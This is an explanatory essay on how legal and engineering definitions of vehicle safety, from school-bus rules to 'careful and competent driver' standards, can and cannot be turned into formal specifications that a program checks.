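# Turning legal and informal definitions of safety into requirements a machine can check

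## What does it mean for a machine to check a safety requirement?

People who build or regulate dangerous machines write requirements, which are statements of what must be true in the world for a system to be acceptable. For example, a train must not enter an occupied stretch of track, and a car must keep a safe distance. Most requirements are in ordinary language, and a person decides whether a given train or car has met them. A computer can make that decision only after someone has rewritten the requirement as conditions on data the computer has. The result is a formal specification, written in a language with exact meaning so that a program can decide whether a given piece of behaviour satisfies it.

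The subject has become pressing because more machines now act without a person watching. An automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without human supervision, does far more in a day than any inspector could review. But much of the law that applies to it uses phrases that legislators wrote for human drivers and judges.

### One traffic rule, from text to formula

Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly broken the Texas version of the American rule on school buses, though the rule is short and looks easy. California's version, which Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22454* reproduces, applies when a driver meets or overtakes a school bus that has stopped to load or unload children and is flashing its red lights. The driver must stop "immediately before passing the schoolbus" and must not pass it until the lights stop flashing.

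To check this, a program needs predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on data, and three will do for a first attempt:

- *near-bus*: a stopped school bus is ahead, and the car's front bumper is within 5 metres of it
- *flashing*: the bus's red lights are flashing
- *stationary*: the car's speed is below 0.1 metres per second

Each predicate has to draw on something in the machine's data. *REDriver* (2024), which describes a system for enforcing traffic rules on a self-driving car while it drives, uses a list of such items, including the car's speed as a number, the colour of the traffic light as one of four values, whether the light is blinking, and the distance to an object ahead. The school-bus rule needs a similar entry for the lamps on the bus, because no formula can refer to them without one.

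Predicates describe single instants, and the rule is about the order in which things happen. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, supplies the missing words. The version in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) has "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", alongside the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "implies". With these the rule becomes:

always ( (near-bus and flashing) implies (stationary until not flashing) )

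Read aloud, the requirement is that at every moment of the drive, if the car is within five metres of a stopped school bus with flashing red lights, the car is stationary and remains so up to some moment when the lights are not flashing. Other driving rules have the same form. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) includes one for a driver who wants to turn right where a sign forbids turning on red. Under this rule, wanting to turn there always implies "stop until green".

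"Until" has a more exact meaning here than in English. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library for checking such formulas, defines "A until B" as true when B holds at some later time and A holds at every time before that. If the recording ends while the lights are still flashing and the car is still waiting, the formula is false because B never happened. Logicians also have a weaker "until" that doesn't require B to happen, so whoever writes the specification must know which one the program uses. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which A must still hold at the moment B becomes true. A car that starts to roll in the same data sample in which the lights go off fails under this definition but passes under the one in *RTAMT*.

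The statute in the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires a longer formula. A driver may proceed once the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the car to go, or the lights stop. The right-hand side of "until" becomes a list joined by "or", and one item on the list is a gesture by a person behind a windscreen. Drivers on a separate roadway need not stop, which adds a condition on the left. Under the statute's definition, a left-turn lane alone does not make two roadways separate.

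*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* follows earlier researchers in dividing this work into two parts. Codification means writing the legal sentence as logic, and concretisation means defining the predicates by replacing vague legal terms with definite conditions and thresholds. Codifying the California rule took one line, but concretising it meant replacing the statute's "immediately before" with a threshold of 5 metres, which legislators did not choose.

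### Scoring the margin

The formula above evaluates to true or false. Engineers often also want to know by what margin a behaviour satisfies or violates it, so they use signal temporal logic, which adds numerical predicates and time limits ("within the next ten seconds") to the operators already described. Its robustness score measures how far a recorded behaviour is from the boundary between the two.

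Suppose a car must always stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front, and it records the gap at three instants. The score at each instant is the gap in metres minus 20.

| Recorded gap | Score at that instant |
|---|---|
| 35 m | +15 |
| 24 m | +4 |
| 18 m | −2 |

"Always" takes the lowest of these scores, since a single bad moment breaks the requirement. The drive therefore scores min(15, 4, −2) = −2, which means it fails by two metres. "Eventually" takes the highest, so the same record would score +15 on the much weaker requirement that the gap reach 20 metres at some point. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. For "A until B", the program considers each moment at which B might become true and takes the lower of B's score at that moment and A's lowest score up to then. It then keeps the highest of these results.

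A positive score means that the behaviour satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a score of zero is inconclusive. A gap of exactly 20 metres therefore gets an inconclusive score, even though it meets the requirement "at least 20 metres" as written in English.

The size of the score is useful too. Yamaguchi and colleagues show two runs of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1, one scoring +0.048 and the other −0.198. The first run passes, but its score shows that it came within about 4% of the limit. Testers can also search for failures by repeatedly changing a simulated situation in whichever direction lowers the score. The score also indicates how large a measurement error would have to be to change the verdict. By the reasoning in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal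 Logic Robustness* (2014), a score of −2 metres is still a violation if the recorded gaps are wrong by less than 2 metres.

The score also omits how long a violation lasts, because "always" keeps only the worst instant. A gap of 18 metres scores −2 whether it lasted a tenth of a second or ten minutes. When a formula combines metres with metres per second, "and" compares the two as bare numbers, so the result depends on the choice of units. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the discrete-time version evaluates only the sampled instants, so if the gap fell to 12 metres between the readings of 24 and 18, the score is still −2.

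### Proof, testing and monitoring

A specification can be put to work in three ways, and they establish quite different things.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a model of a system satisfies its formal specification. A proof of the school-bus formula would cover every approach speed and every moment at which the lights might come on, including combinations that no tester would think to try. One of the best-known successes is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). The proofs for seL4 imply that it is free of whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows.

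The word "model" in that definition matters because a proof about a model depends on assumptions about the physical world. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that some assumptions of this kind will always remain and need validating by other means. A kernel needs fairly few of them. For a car they include the grip of the tyres, the response of the brakes and whether the camera reports the bus's lights at all. A proof that the planning software never passes a flashing bus applies only when the software has received the message "flashing". Engineers can't simply extend the proof to the camera. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that exact verification of systems joining neural networks to logical rules is NP-hard, which means that no known method copes with large cases in general, and that researchers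 settle for approximate checks.

The cost of writing proofs used to be the other great obstacle, but it is falling. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model, because a small, trustworthy proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. This argument about proofs is sound, but a valid proof can still rest on false assumptions.

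In testing, the more modest method, a program checks whether particular recorded or simulated runs satisfy the specification. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) did this with parts of the UK Highway Code in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*. They stored every vehicle's position and orientation at each time step in a database, and wrote the rules as database queries that return pass or fail. Some checks apply at every step. Others apply at, just before or just after a triggering event. For example, one checks that a car leaving a highway had its indicator on for the five seconds before it crossed into the exit lane. The method needs no model of the car's software, so it works equally well on a car whose inner workings nobody understands.

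Testing cannot show what would happen in runs that nobody tried. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a requirement for less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. By ordinary statistics, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without an accident. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than three years, and they would be on the road unverified the whole time. Simulation avoids the delay but requires trusting the simulator.

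A test can also pass because the situation it covers never arose. The school-bus formula has the form "if this, then that", so a car that never meets a school bus satisfies it. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a system that must answer every request within five time units. A run with no requests scores +1, only because the request signal stayed one unit below the level that counts as a request. Their library can separate inputs from outputs and flag such a pass as vacuous. A tester who looks only at the plain score would not notice that the car had never met a school bus.

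A runtime monitor is a program that checks a specification against a system's data while the system operates. Because the data come from the real car on the real road, the monitor needs no simulator and no guess about which situations will come up. However, partway through a drive there may not be enough data to decide whether a formula is true. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem. While the car waits behind the bus, "stationary until not flashing" can't yet be decided, but a breach can be detected in the first sample in which the car moves while the lights flash. When a formula depends on data up to a fixed time ahead, Yamaguchi and colleagues delay the verdict by that amount, so a monitor for "respond within five seconds" may answer five seconds late.

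A system that detects a breach also needs a way to respond to it. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as required. The monitor alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from now on, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Someone has to design that response, and the response needs to be checked too.

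### Two different questions

All three methods check whether the system satisfies the specification, but not whether the specification matches what its authors meant.

The school-bus formula above fails on the second question. Suppose a car is three metres from the bus, travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, when the red lights come on. At that instant *near-bus* and *flashing* are both true and *stationary* is false, so the car has violated the formula, though no brakes could have prevented it. Formal verification would quickly turn up this case, which is a fault in the formula. The obvious repair is to exempt any car that could not have stopped in time when the lights came on. That requires assuming a braking rate, another number absent from the statute, and it has the unwelcome effect of exempting cars more often the faster they approach.

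Sometimes an instruction has two meanings. Fushimi and colleagues use the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". A robot may drive through A on its way to B if "while avoiding A" applies only to C, but not if it applies to the whole instruction. Each reading has its own formula, and a robot can satisfy the first while doing what its user wanted to forbid. Fushimi and colleagues therefore produce both formulas and let the user choose. Harper and colleagues, who had to turn "not get too close" into a distance, similarly found no practical way to decide whether a check matches the rule it came from except having people review it.

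### Rules and standards

Some legal requirements are much further from a formula than the school-bus one because they are standards rather than rules. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance, from standards, which leave it to later judgment. A speed limit is a rule because once the legislature has set it at 30 miles per hour, only the car's speed remains to be found out. "Reasonable care", the duty at the centre of accident law, is a standard. It means roughly the care that a sensible person would have taken in the circumstances, and a court decides what that was after the accident.

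Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules, which get their content before people act, from standards, which get it afterwards. He argued that rules are usually more expensive to write, because someone has to settle the details beforehand, while standards are usually more expensive to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the courts that later judge them.

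Laws often combine standards with numeric rules. Texas law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the circumstances then existing", which is a standard, and in the next section sets limits such as 30 miles per hour on streets in an urban district. Exceeding a limit is prima facie evidence that the speed was unreasonable, meaning evidence that suffices unless the driver rebuts it. A driver below the limit can still be going too fast if there is a special hazard. A program that compares the speedometer with 30 therefore checks whether the speed is presumed unreasonable, which doesn't settle whether the driver met the standard.

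A formal specification has to be a rule in this sense, and an extreme one, because all of its content must be fixed before the machine moves. An engineer who writes a formula for "reasonable and prudent" speed is therefore deciding in advance which speeds qualify in every combination of rain, traffic and pedestrians the car will ever meet. A Texas court would otherwise decide that question for one street, after hearing the evidence.

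## What do laws and engineering standards mean by "safe"?

Courts have had a formula for reasonable care since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand decided *United States v. Carroll Towing*. In 1944 a barge loaded with flour, the *Anna C*, had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk, with nobody aboard to notice the leak. Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. He wrote that the answer depends on whether B is less than P times L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss.

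Suppose a sensor costs £400 to fit and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash costing £200,000. The expected saving is £200, so by Hand's test a maker who leaves the sensor out hasn't been negligent. This calculation is easy with numbers, but Hand had none for the case he decided. He pointed to the crowded wartime harbour and the short January days, and concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he conceded that the burden of taking precautions is the only factor a court can ever quantify, and that often it can't quantify even that. American judges usually don't give juries a formula.

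A program that applied the formula to a crash would need the values of B, P and L for every precaution the defendant skipped. A car's log records what the car did, so it contains none of these values.

British law on workplace safety uses a similar calculation but favours precaution. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when the unsupported side of an underground road fell on him, and the Coal Board argued that it couldn't afford to shore up every road. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Engineers call the risk that remains after the required precautions "as low as reasonably practicable". The £400 sensor costs twice what it saves. Few people would call that grossly disproportionate, so an employer under this duty would probably have to fit it. The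 Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has not set a ratio for gross disproportion, though its guidance mentions factors of up to ten for high risks to the public.

The two tests also differ in who has to prove what. In a negligence case the injured person must show that the defendant was careless. In a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the employer must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A programmer would therefore have to make the check return "pass" for negligence and "fail" for the workplace duty when data are missing.

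### Unreasonable risk

Vehicle law and car engineering mostly use the phrase "unreasonable risk". The US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines motor vehicle safety as protection of the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in them, but does not specify how much risk is unreasonable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applies the phrase. NHTSA staff look for a behaviour or design fault they can connect with a pattern of losses, and can then require a recall. One recall concerned a driving system that its makers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

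Koopman and Widen set out how ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, defines safety. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury to people. A program could calculate this risk, given the data. But a risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which no sensor or database supplies.

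ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, uses the same definition of safety but covers systems that work as designed and still don't perform well enough. For example, it covers an intact camera that can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun, while ISO 26262 covers a camera with a broken wire.

In practice, engineers rate each hazard separately by its severity, how often the vehicle will be exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. Koopman and Widen point out that the last rating is awkward when the vehicle has no driver. They add that ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to total the risks, so a car with two hundred hazards, each just below the tolerable level, could pass. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends totalling them, but it lets the developer define "safe" in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptable.

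Definitions of "unreasonable risk" tend to be circular. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposal from SAE, an engineers' society. Under the proposal, a performance shortfall is an unreasonable risk only when, judging by its frequency and severity, it presents an unreasonable risk in the conditions for which the maker has declared the system. An engineer learns from this to consider frequency and severity, but not what level of either is unreasonable.

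The word "unreasonable" at least implies that some risk is acceptable. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found that Germany's implementing rules for driverless cars are inconsistent about this. One provision requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. A second allows the general risk typical of local traffic. A third requires test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. The first provision would be the easiest to write as a formula ("always, no harm"), but no vehicle on a public road could meet it.

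### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels safely if it travels to "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act leaves it to the transport secretary to define what is acceptable in a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

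The Department for Transport, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on a draft of the statement, recounts how hard the yardstick has been to define. The Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, had earlier put forward three candidates:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

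Everyone who replied agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and many wanted to know what it meant. The department asked for evidence again in the summer of 2025 and reported that no clear definition had emerged. People instead named behaviours, such as smooth control and anticipating hazards, and they named many of the same ones when asked what a driver *better* than careful and competent would do.

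The draft of 17 June 2026 builds on those behaviours. Its ten principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

1. use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt their driving to road and weather conditions
5. behave in a predictable manner
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
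7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account, in their design, of the territory where they will operate

These vary widely in how easily a program could check them. Parts of the first and ninth are already close to predicates, since a speed limit is a number and a permitted area can be a line on a map. The fourth includes keeping "safe margins" without specifying how large they must be. Checking the fifth would require information about what other people on the road expected the car to do. The sixth includes avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which can't be checked from a recording of a single drive.

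Under the tenth principle, when a developer compares a vehicle with human drivers, the data must represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This sets a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. The standard is also hard to measure, because calculating a collision rate requires both the number of collisions and the miles driven. Police record collisions, but nobody routinely counts the miles that sober, attentive people drive.

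One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or performance matching the safest few per cent of them, but the department declined. British trials will be too small for some years to give statistically significant results. A fair benchmark is hard to set because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble with their data. Collision figures also arrive too late, since the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it has a collision record.

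By contrast, an examiner can observe behaviours beforehand. The agency that runs British driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This would make the phrase more definite, but a human examiner would still have to apply it.

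The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be, collectively, as safe as those drivers. Inferring safe outcomes from good driving behaviour is a judgement, which the Act partly checks by requiring the transport secretary to assess the whole fleet's performance every year.

The government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), gave 9 September as the consultation's closing date. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published on 10 September, the transport-technology association ITS UK supports the draft as a foundation but argues that it needs clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), Beyond the Vote's unofficial summary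 of a ministerial letter.

### How many miles a number would take

A well-known calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, supports the department's point about volumes of evidence. American drivers were then having 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher.

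Assume that deaths happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of none in *n* miles is then e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough that cars exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Britain requires a longer test because its roads have a lower death rate. At roughly five deaths per billion vehicle miles, the cars would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same throughout, but any developer would want to update it.

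A fleet that is truly twice as safe as the American benchmark would also fail the test nearly four times in five. It would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or about 22%.

All of this concerns deaths, which are rare. Injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, and at that rate fewer than 4 million injury-free miles are enough. *Automated vehicles* cites research by Waymo, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Only 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance at the American benchmark rate, so an absence of deaths would have meant little, but the injury figure is informative. The department cautions that the research comes from one operator, outside Britain. The statistical objection is therefore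 strong against a target for deaths that a maker must meet before launch, but much weaker against a target for injuries once a large fleet is running.

### UN Regulation No. 185

Carmakers sell across borders, and the department gives international alignment as one reason for keeping to "careful and competent". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum voted on the new regulation on 24 June 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes the regulation as a draft. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, so it would enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* wrongly said this would take "roughly one month".

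Most of the regulation's requirements apply to the manufacturer. According to UN News, a company must have an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system. It must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible, and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After launch, the company must monitor and report on the system's performance, and each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, also lists requirements for the driving system on the road, such as avoiding collisions with safety-relevant objects, obeying traffic law and managing the handover to a human driver.

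Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The drafts also include the driver benchmark, as a "general concept" of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver.

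GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on that concept, under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept. One company might compare its car with a numerical model of a driver and another with a list of good behaviours, and neither approach is presumed to be better. Two cars could then meet the same requirement in the regulation by different measures, and a program written to check one company's measure would not work for the other's.

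### Stated in objective terms

By contrast, the 1966 US Act that refers to unreasonable risk requires every federal motor vehicle safety standard to be stated in "objective" terms. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the court read that word strictly. The standard at issue required cars to protect their occupants in a crash without any action by the occupants, which in practice meant airbags. Testers would drive a car into a barrier at 30 miles per hour and read instruments inside a dummy.

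A federal appeals court upheld much of the rule, including the regulator's power to demand technology that was still under development, but it rejected the dummy. Two laboratories could build dummies that both met the specification but had necks of different flexibility, and the same car might pass with one and fail with the other. The court held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than subjective opinion. The regulator had to specify a better dummy.

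That is close to what a programmer expects of a predicate. "Careful and competent" would not meet that expectation, and neither would an assessor's finding that a safety case is convincing. But this exactness limits what the standards cover. Koopman and Widen describe the federal standards as specific tests of specific features, mainly on conventional vehicles, and as necessary but not sufficient for safety. American law leaves much of the remainder to recalls, which again depend on the vague phrase "unreasonable risk".

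The two traditions are now meeting in the United States, which belongs to a separate UN agreement with its own, non-binding version of the new rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of that version has no single bright-line performance metric. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on whether the draft conflicts with existing US standards. It cites as its legal authority the section of the US Code that now contains the "objective terms" requirement. Under *Chrysler*, NHTSA would probably have trouble turning a text built around safety cases into a federal standard without rewriting much of it.

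### The same car under different definitions

| Definition | What it judges | When | One case or many | What a checker would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | conduct | after an accident | one accident | costs and benefits of each precaution left out |
| As low as reasonably practicable | conduct | before; a court may review it later | one risk at a time | the same, plus the ratio that counts as gross |
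| Unreasonable risk (ISO 26262, ISO 21448) | expected outcomes | before release | one design, hazard by hazard | probability and severity of each harm, and what society tolerates |
| Unreasonable risk (US recalls) | mostly actual outcomes | after sale | a fleet | incident reports and what links them |
| Careful and competent (Britain) | conduct, then outcomes | at authorisation, then yearly | a type of vehicle, then the fleet | how such a driver would behave; later, collision rates |
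| US vehicle standards | measured performance | before sale | any vehicle of the model | instrument readings |

A car can pass on one row and fail on another. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it judges the junction to be clear, and a study showing that this prevents rear-end collisions and improves safety overall. The car does well on outcomes across a fleet, but it breaks the law by design. If it hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, a court could find negligence in that case regardless of the study's results.

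The rows also suit different tools. A runtime monitor has data from one car at one moment, which is enough to check some kinds of conduct, such as whether the car stopped at a stop sign. It can't establish a collision rate, which requires every car's mileage and a figure for human drivers for comparison.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen argue against treating safety as a single quantity to improve. They cite incidents that existing definitions handle badly. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation safely, and nobody could definitively trace an injury to any of these incidents. A stationary car satisfies almost any formula about collisions, even while it blocks a fire engine. They also imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian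 deaths, which would count as a success if judged only by the overall death rate.

They therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, limits that the people affected place on risk or other aspects of the system. These can include limits on overall risk, on particular risks, and on patterns such as harm concentrated in one neighbourhood. They also drop the usual qualification that a system need only be safe "in a given environment", because a driverless car must itself detect when it has left the conditions it was built for.

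Koopman and Widen's definition suits a checker better than the definitions it would replace. A formal specification is often a list of conditions joined by "and", so a good result on one can't make up for failure on another. Some of their constraints would translate fairly directly, such as requiring a car to pull out of the travel lanes when a fire truck with its siren and lights on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. But the permitted constraints include the absence of unreasonable risk, so the list can still include that undefined phrase. Koopman and Widen also acknowledge that some requirements will come from future court decisions.

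Nolte and colleagues doubt that the new vocabulary was necessary. They think existing definitions of risk were already broad enough, provided that "harm" includes damage to things people value, such as mobility or obedience to the law. Under either wording, someone has to decide whose losses count. The UN's experts faced this question in May 2026, when the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs, some of the experts questioned whether a car should then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a July meeting.

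## Why can the legal words not simply be turned into code?

The experts who argued about insects had met a problem that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described in 1958. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, which someone has to decide because there is no answer to look up. He later called this property open texture. Even a word that looks clear today can have it, because new things keep appearing. For example, a list of every vehicle on sale in 1958 would have left out the electric scooter.

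The word "vehicle" matters a good deal to a driverless car, which has to keep its distance from vehicles. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, report on a project that wrote German motorway rules as logic. They imagine an engineer who trains the car's vision only on wheeled vehicles, while the project's lawyer assumes that a vehicle needn't have wheels. The car then behaves wrongly near rail vehicles. (Trams do have wheels, so the example is a little off, but the mistake is an easy one to make.)

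### Other things the words leave open

Unlike open texture, which concerns new kinds of case, vague thresholds cause trouble even in ordinary ones. *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) examines Queensland's overtaking rules and lists "clear view" among the expressions that an automated vehicle can hardly follow. On a fast road, a view of 20 metres is obviously too short and a view of two kilometres is obviously long enough, but there is no exact distance in between at which the view becomes clear. An engineer can set the threshold at 300 metres, but the program will then treat a view of 301 metres as clear and one of 299 metres as not clear, a distinction no police officer would make.

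Bhuiyan and colleagues also list "can safely overtake", which better measurement alone could not settle. Even if the car could calculate that overtaking a tractor carried a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision, someone would still have to decide whether saving forty seconds is worth that risk. "Reasonable" care and "unreasonable" risk are evaluative in the same way. A programmer can always choose a figure, but doing so means making the value judgement that the law left to a court or a regulator.

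Many rules also have exceptions that nobody has listed. Under the German rule on following distance, a driver must "generally" stay far enough back to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The lawyers on Westhofen's project could name some exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic, but they couldn't name them all. Often the text doesn't even include a word like "generally" to show that exceptions exist. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) mentions a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital. American law recognises a defence of necessity for many offences, but speed limit signs don't mention it. The paper also quotes Patrick Lin's example of a small branch that sticks out over the road. A human driver drifts across the double yellow line to get round it, while an automated car that treats the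 line as absolute stops suddenly and is hit by the car behind.

Special logics can represent exceptions once someone has written them down. But *The Rule of Law or Robots* claims that every legal text, applied literally, departs from the law in at least one case, and that nobody can know in advance which one. This may be too strong for very narrow technical rules, but it seems about right for traffic law.

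Readers also rely on knowing what a rule is for. Hart's critic Lon Fuller asked whether the park rule would forbid mounting a working wartime truck on a pedestal as a memorial. People hesitate because they assume that the rule exists to keep the park quiet and safe, not because of open texture, since a truck is certainly a vehicle. Hartzog and colleagues describe a similar case on the road. A repair crew goes home and forgets to take down an electronic construction-zone sign, and a robotic car obeys it, driving at 15 miles per hour on a freeway. A human driver would notice that there were no roadworks and conclude that the sign was a mistake.

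Finally, the meaning a programmer needs may not exist yet. In 1948 an engineer could sensibly have read "reasonably practicable" as an even balance of cost against benefit. Lord Justice Asquith's 1949 judgment made that reading wrong by requiring a precaution unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and he applied this test to a death that had already happened.

### The congruence problem

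Even if the engineers fill all these gaps with something definite, they still need to know whether the coded rule means the same as the legal rule. Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem.

Their definition starts from an old idea in linguistics, which separates a symbol (the word "vehicle"), the concept behind it, and the referents, meaning the actual things the concept picks out. Write C(*s*) for the set of things that a person counts under the word *s*. Two people's understandings are congruent if, for every word *s* that they share,

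C₁(*s*) = C₂(*s*)

In the example above, the lawyer's set for "vehicle" contains rail vehicles and the engineer's doesn't. Both could approve the sentence "keep a safe distance from vehicles" and never discover that they disagree. In a real project, the lawyer's reading passes through requirements engineers, programmers, test designers and suppliers, and the set can change at each handover.

Ideally, a program that encodes a whole rule would classify every traffic scenario as lawful or unlawful exactly as a legal expert would. Westhofen and colleagues don't think anyone will achieve this for traffic rules. Their weaker aim is for the expert to agree as often as possible when the program reports compliance.

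They therefore wrote each rule twice, once to detect clear compliance and once to detect clear violations. For the distance rule, the program reports a violation only if the car is too close, is outside a convoy and is moving faster than 10 metres per second. It reports compliance only if every car outside a convoy has enough room. A car that follows too closely at 5 metres per second, perhaps because it is pulling away from a traffic light, gets neither verdict, so a person has to decide.

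The project brought together a carmaker, a law firm and a software company. It identified just over 160 rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them, of which 62% were complete. The rules used more than 600 terms. The team left fewer than 60 of these without a full definition, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts. One such term is enough to make a rule incomplete, so less than a tenth of the terms left more than a third of the formalised rules incomplete.

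Even 62% is probably too high, because Westhofen and colleagues classed about half of the terms, including "vehicle", as "observable". This means they assumed that the car's sensors could recognise the thing from an ordinary description. A rule can therefore count as complete even if lawyers and engineers understand its most basic word differently. They say that this assumption needs justifying. They also treat the law as having one agreed reading, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

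### The semantic gap

Congruence compares two readings of a written rule. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) looks at intentions that nobody wrote down. It defines the semantic gap, which exists even where no law applies, as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification explicitly requires.

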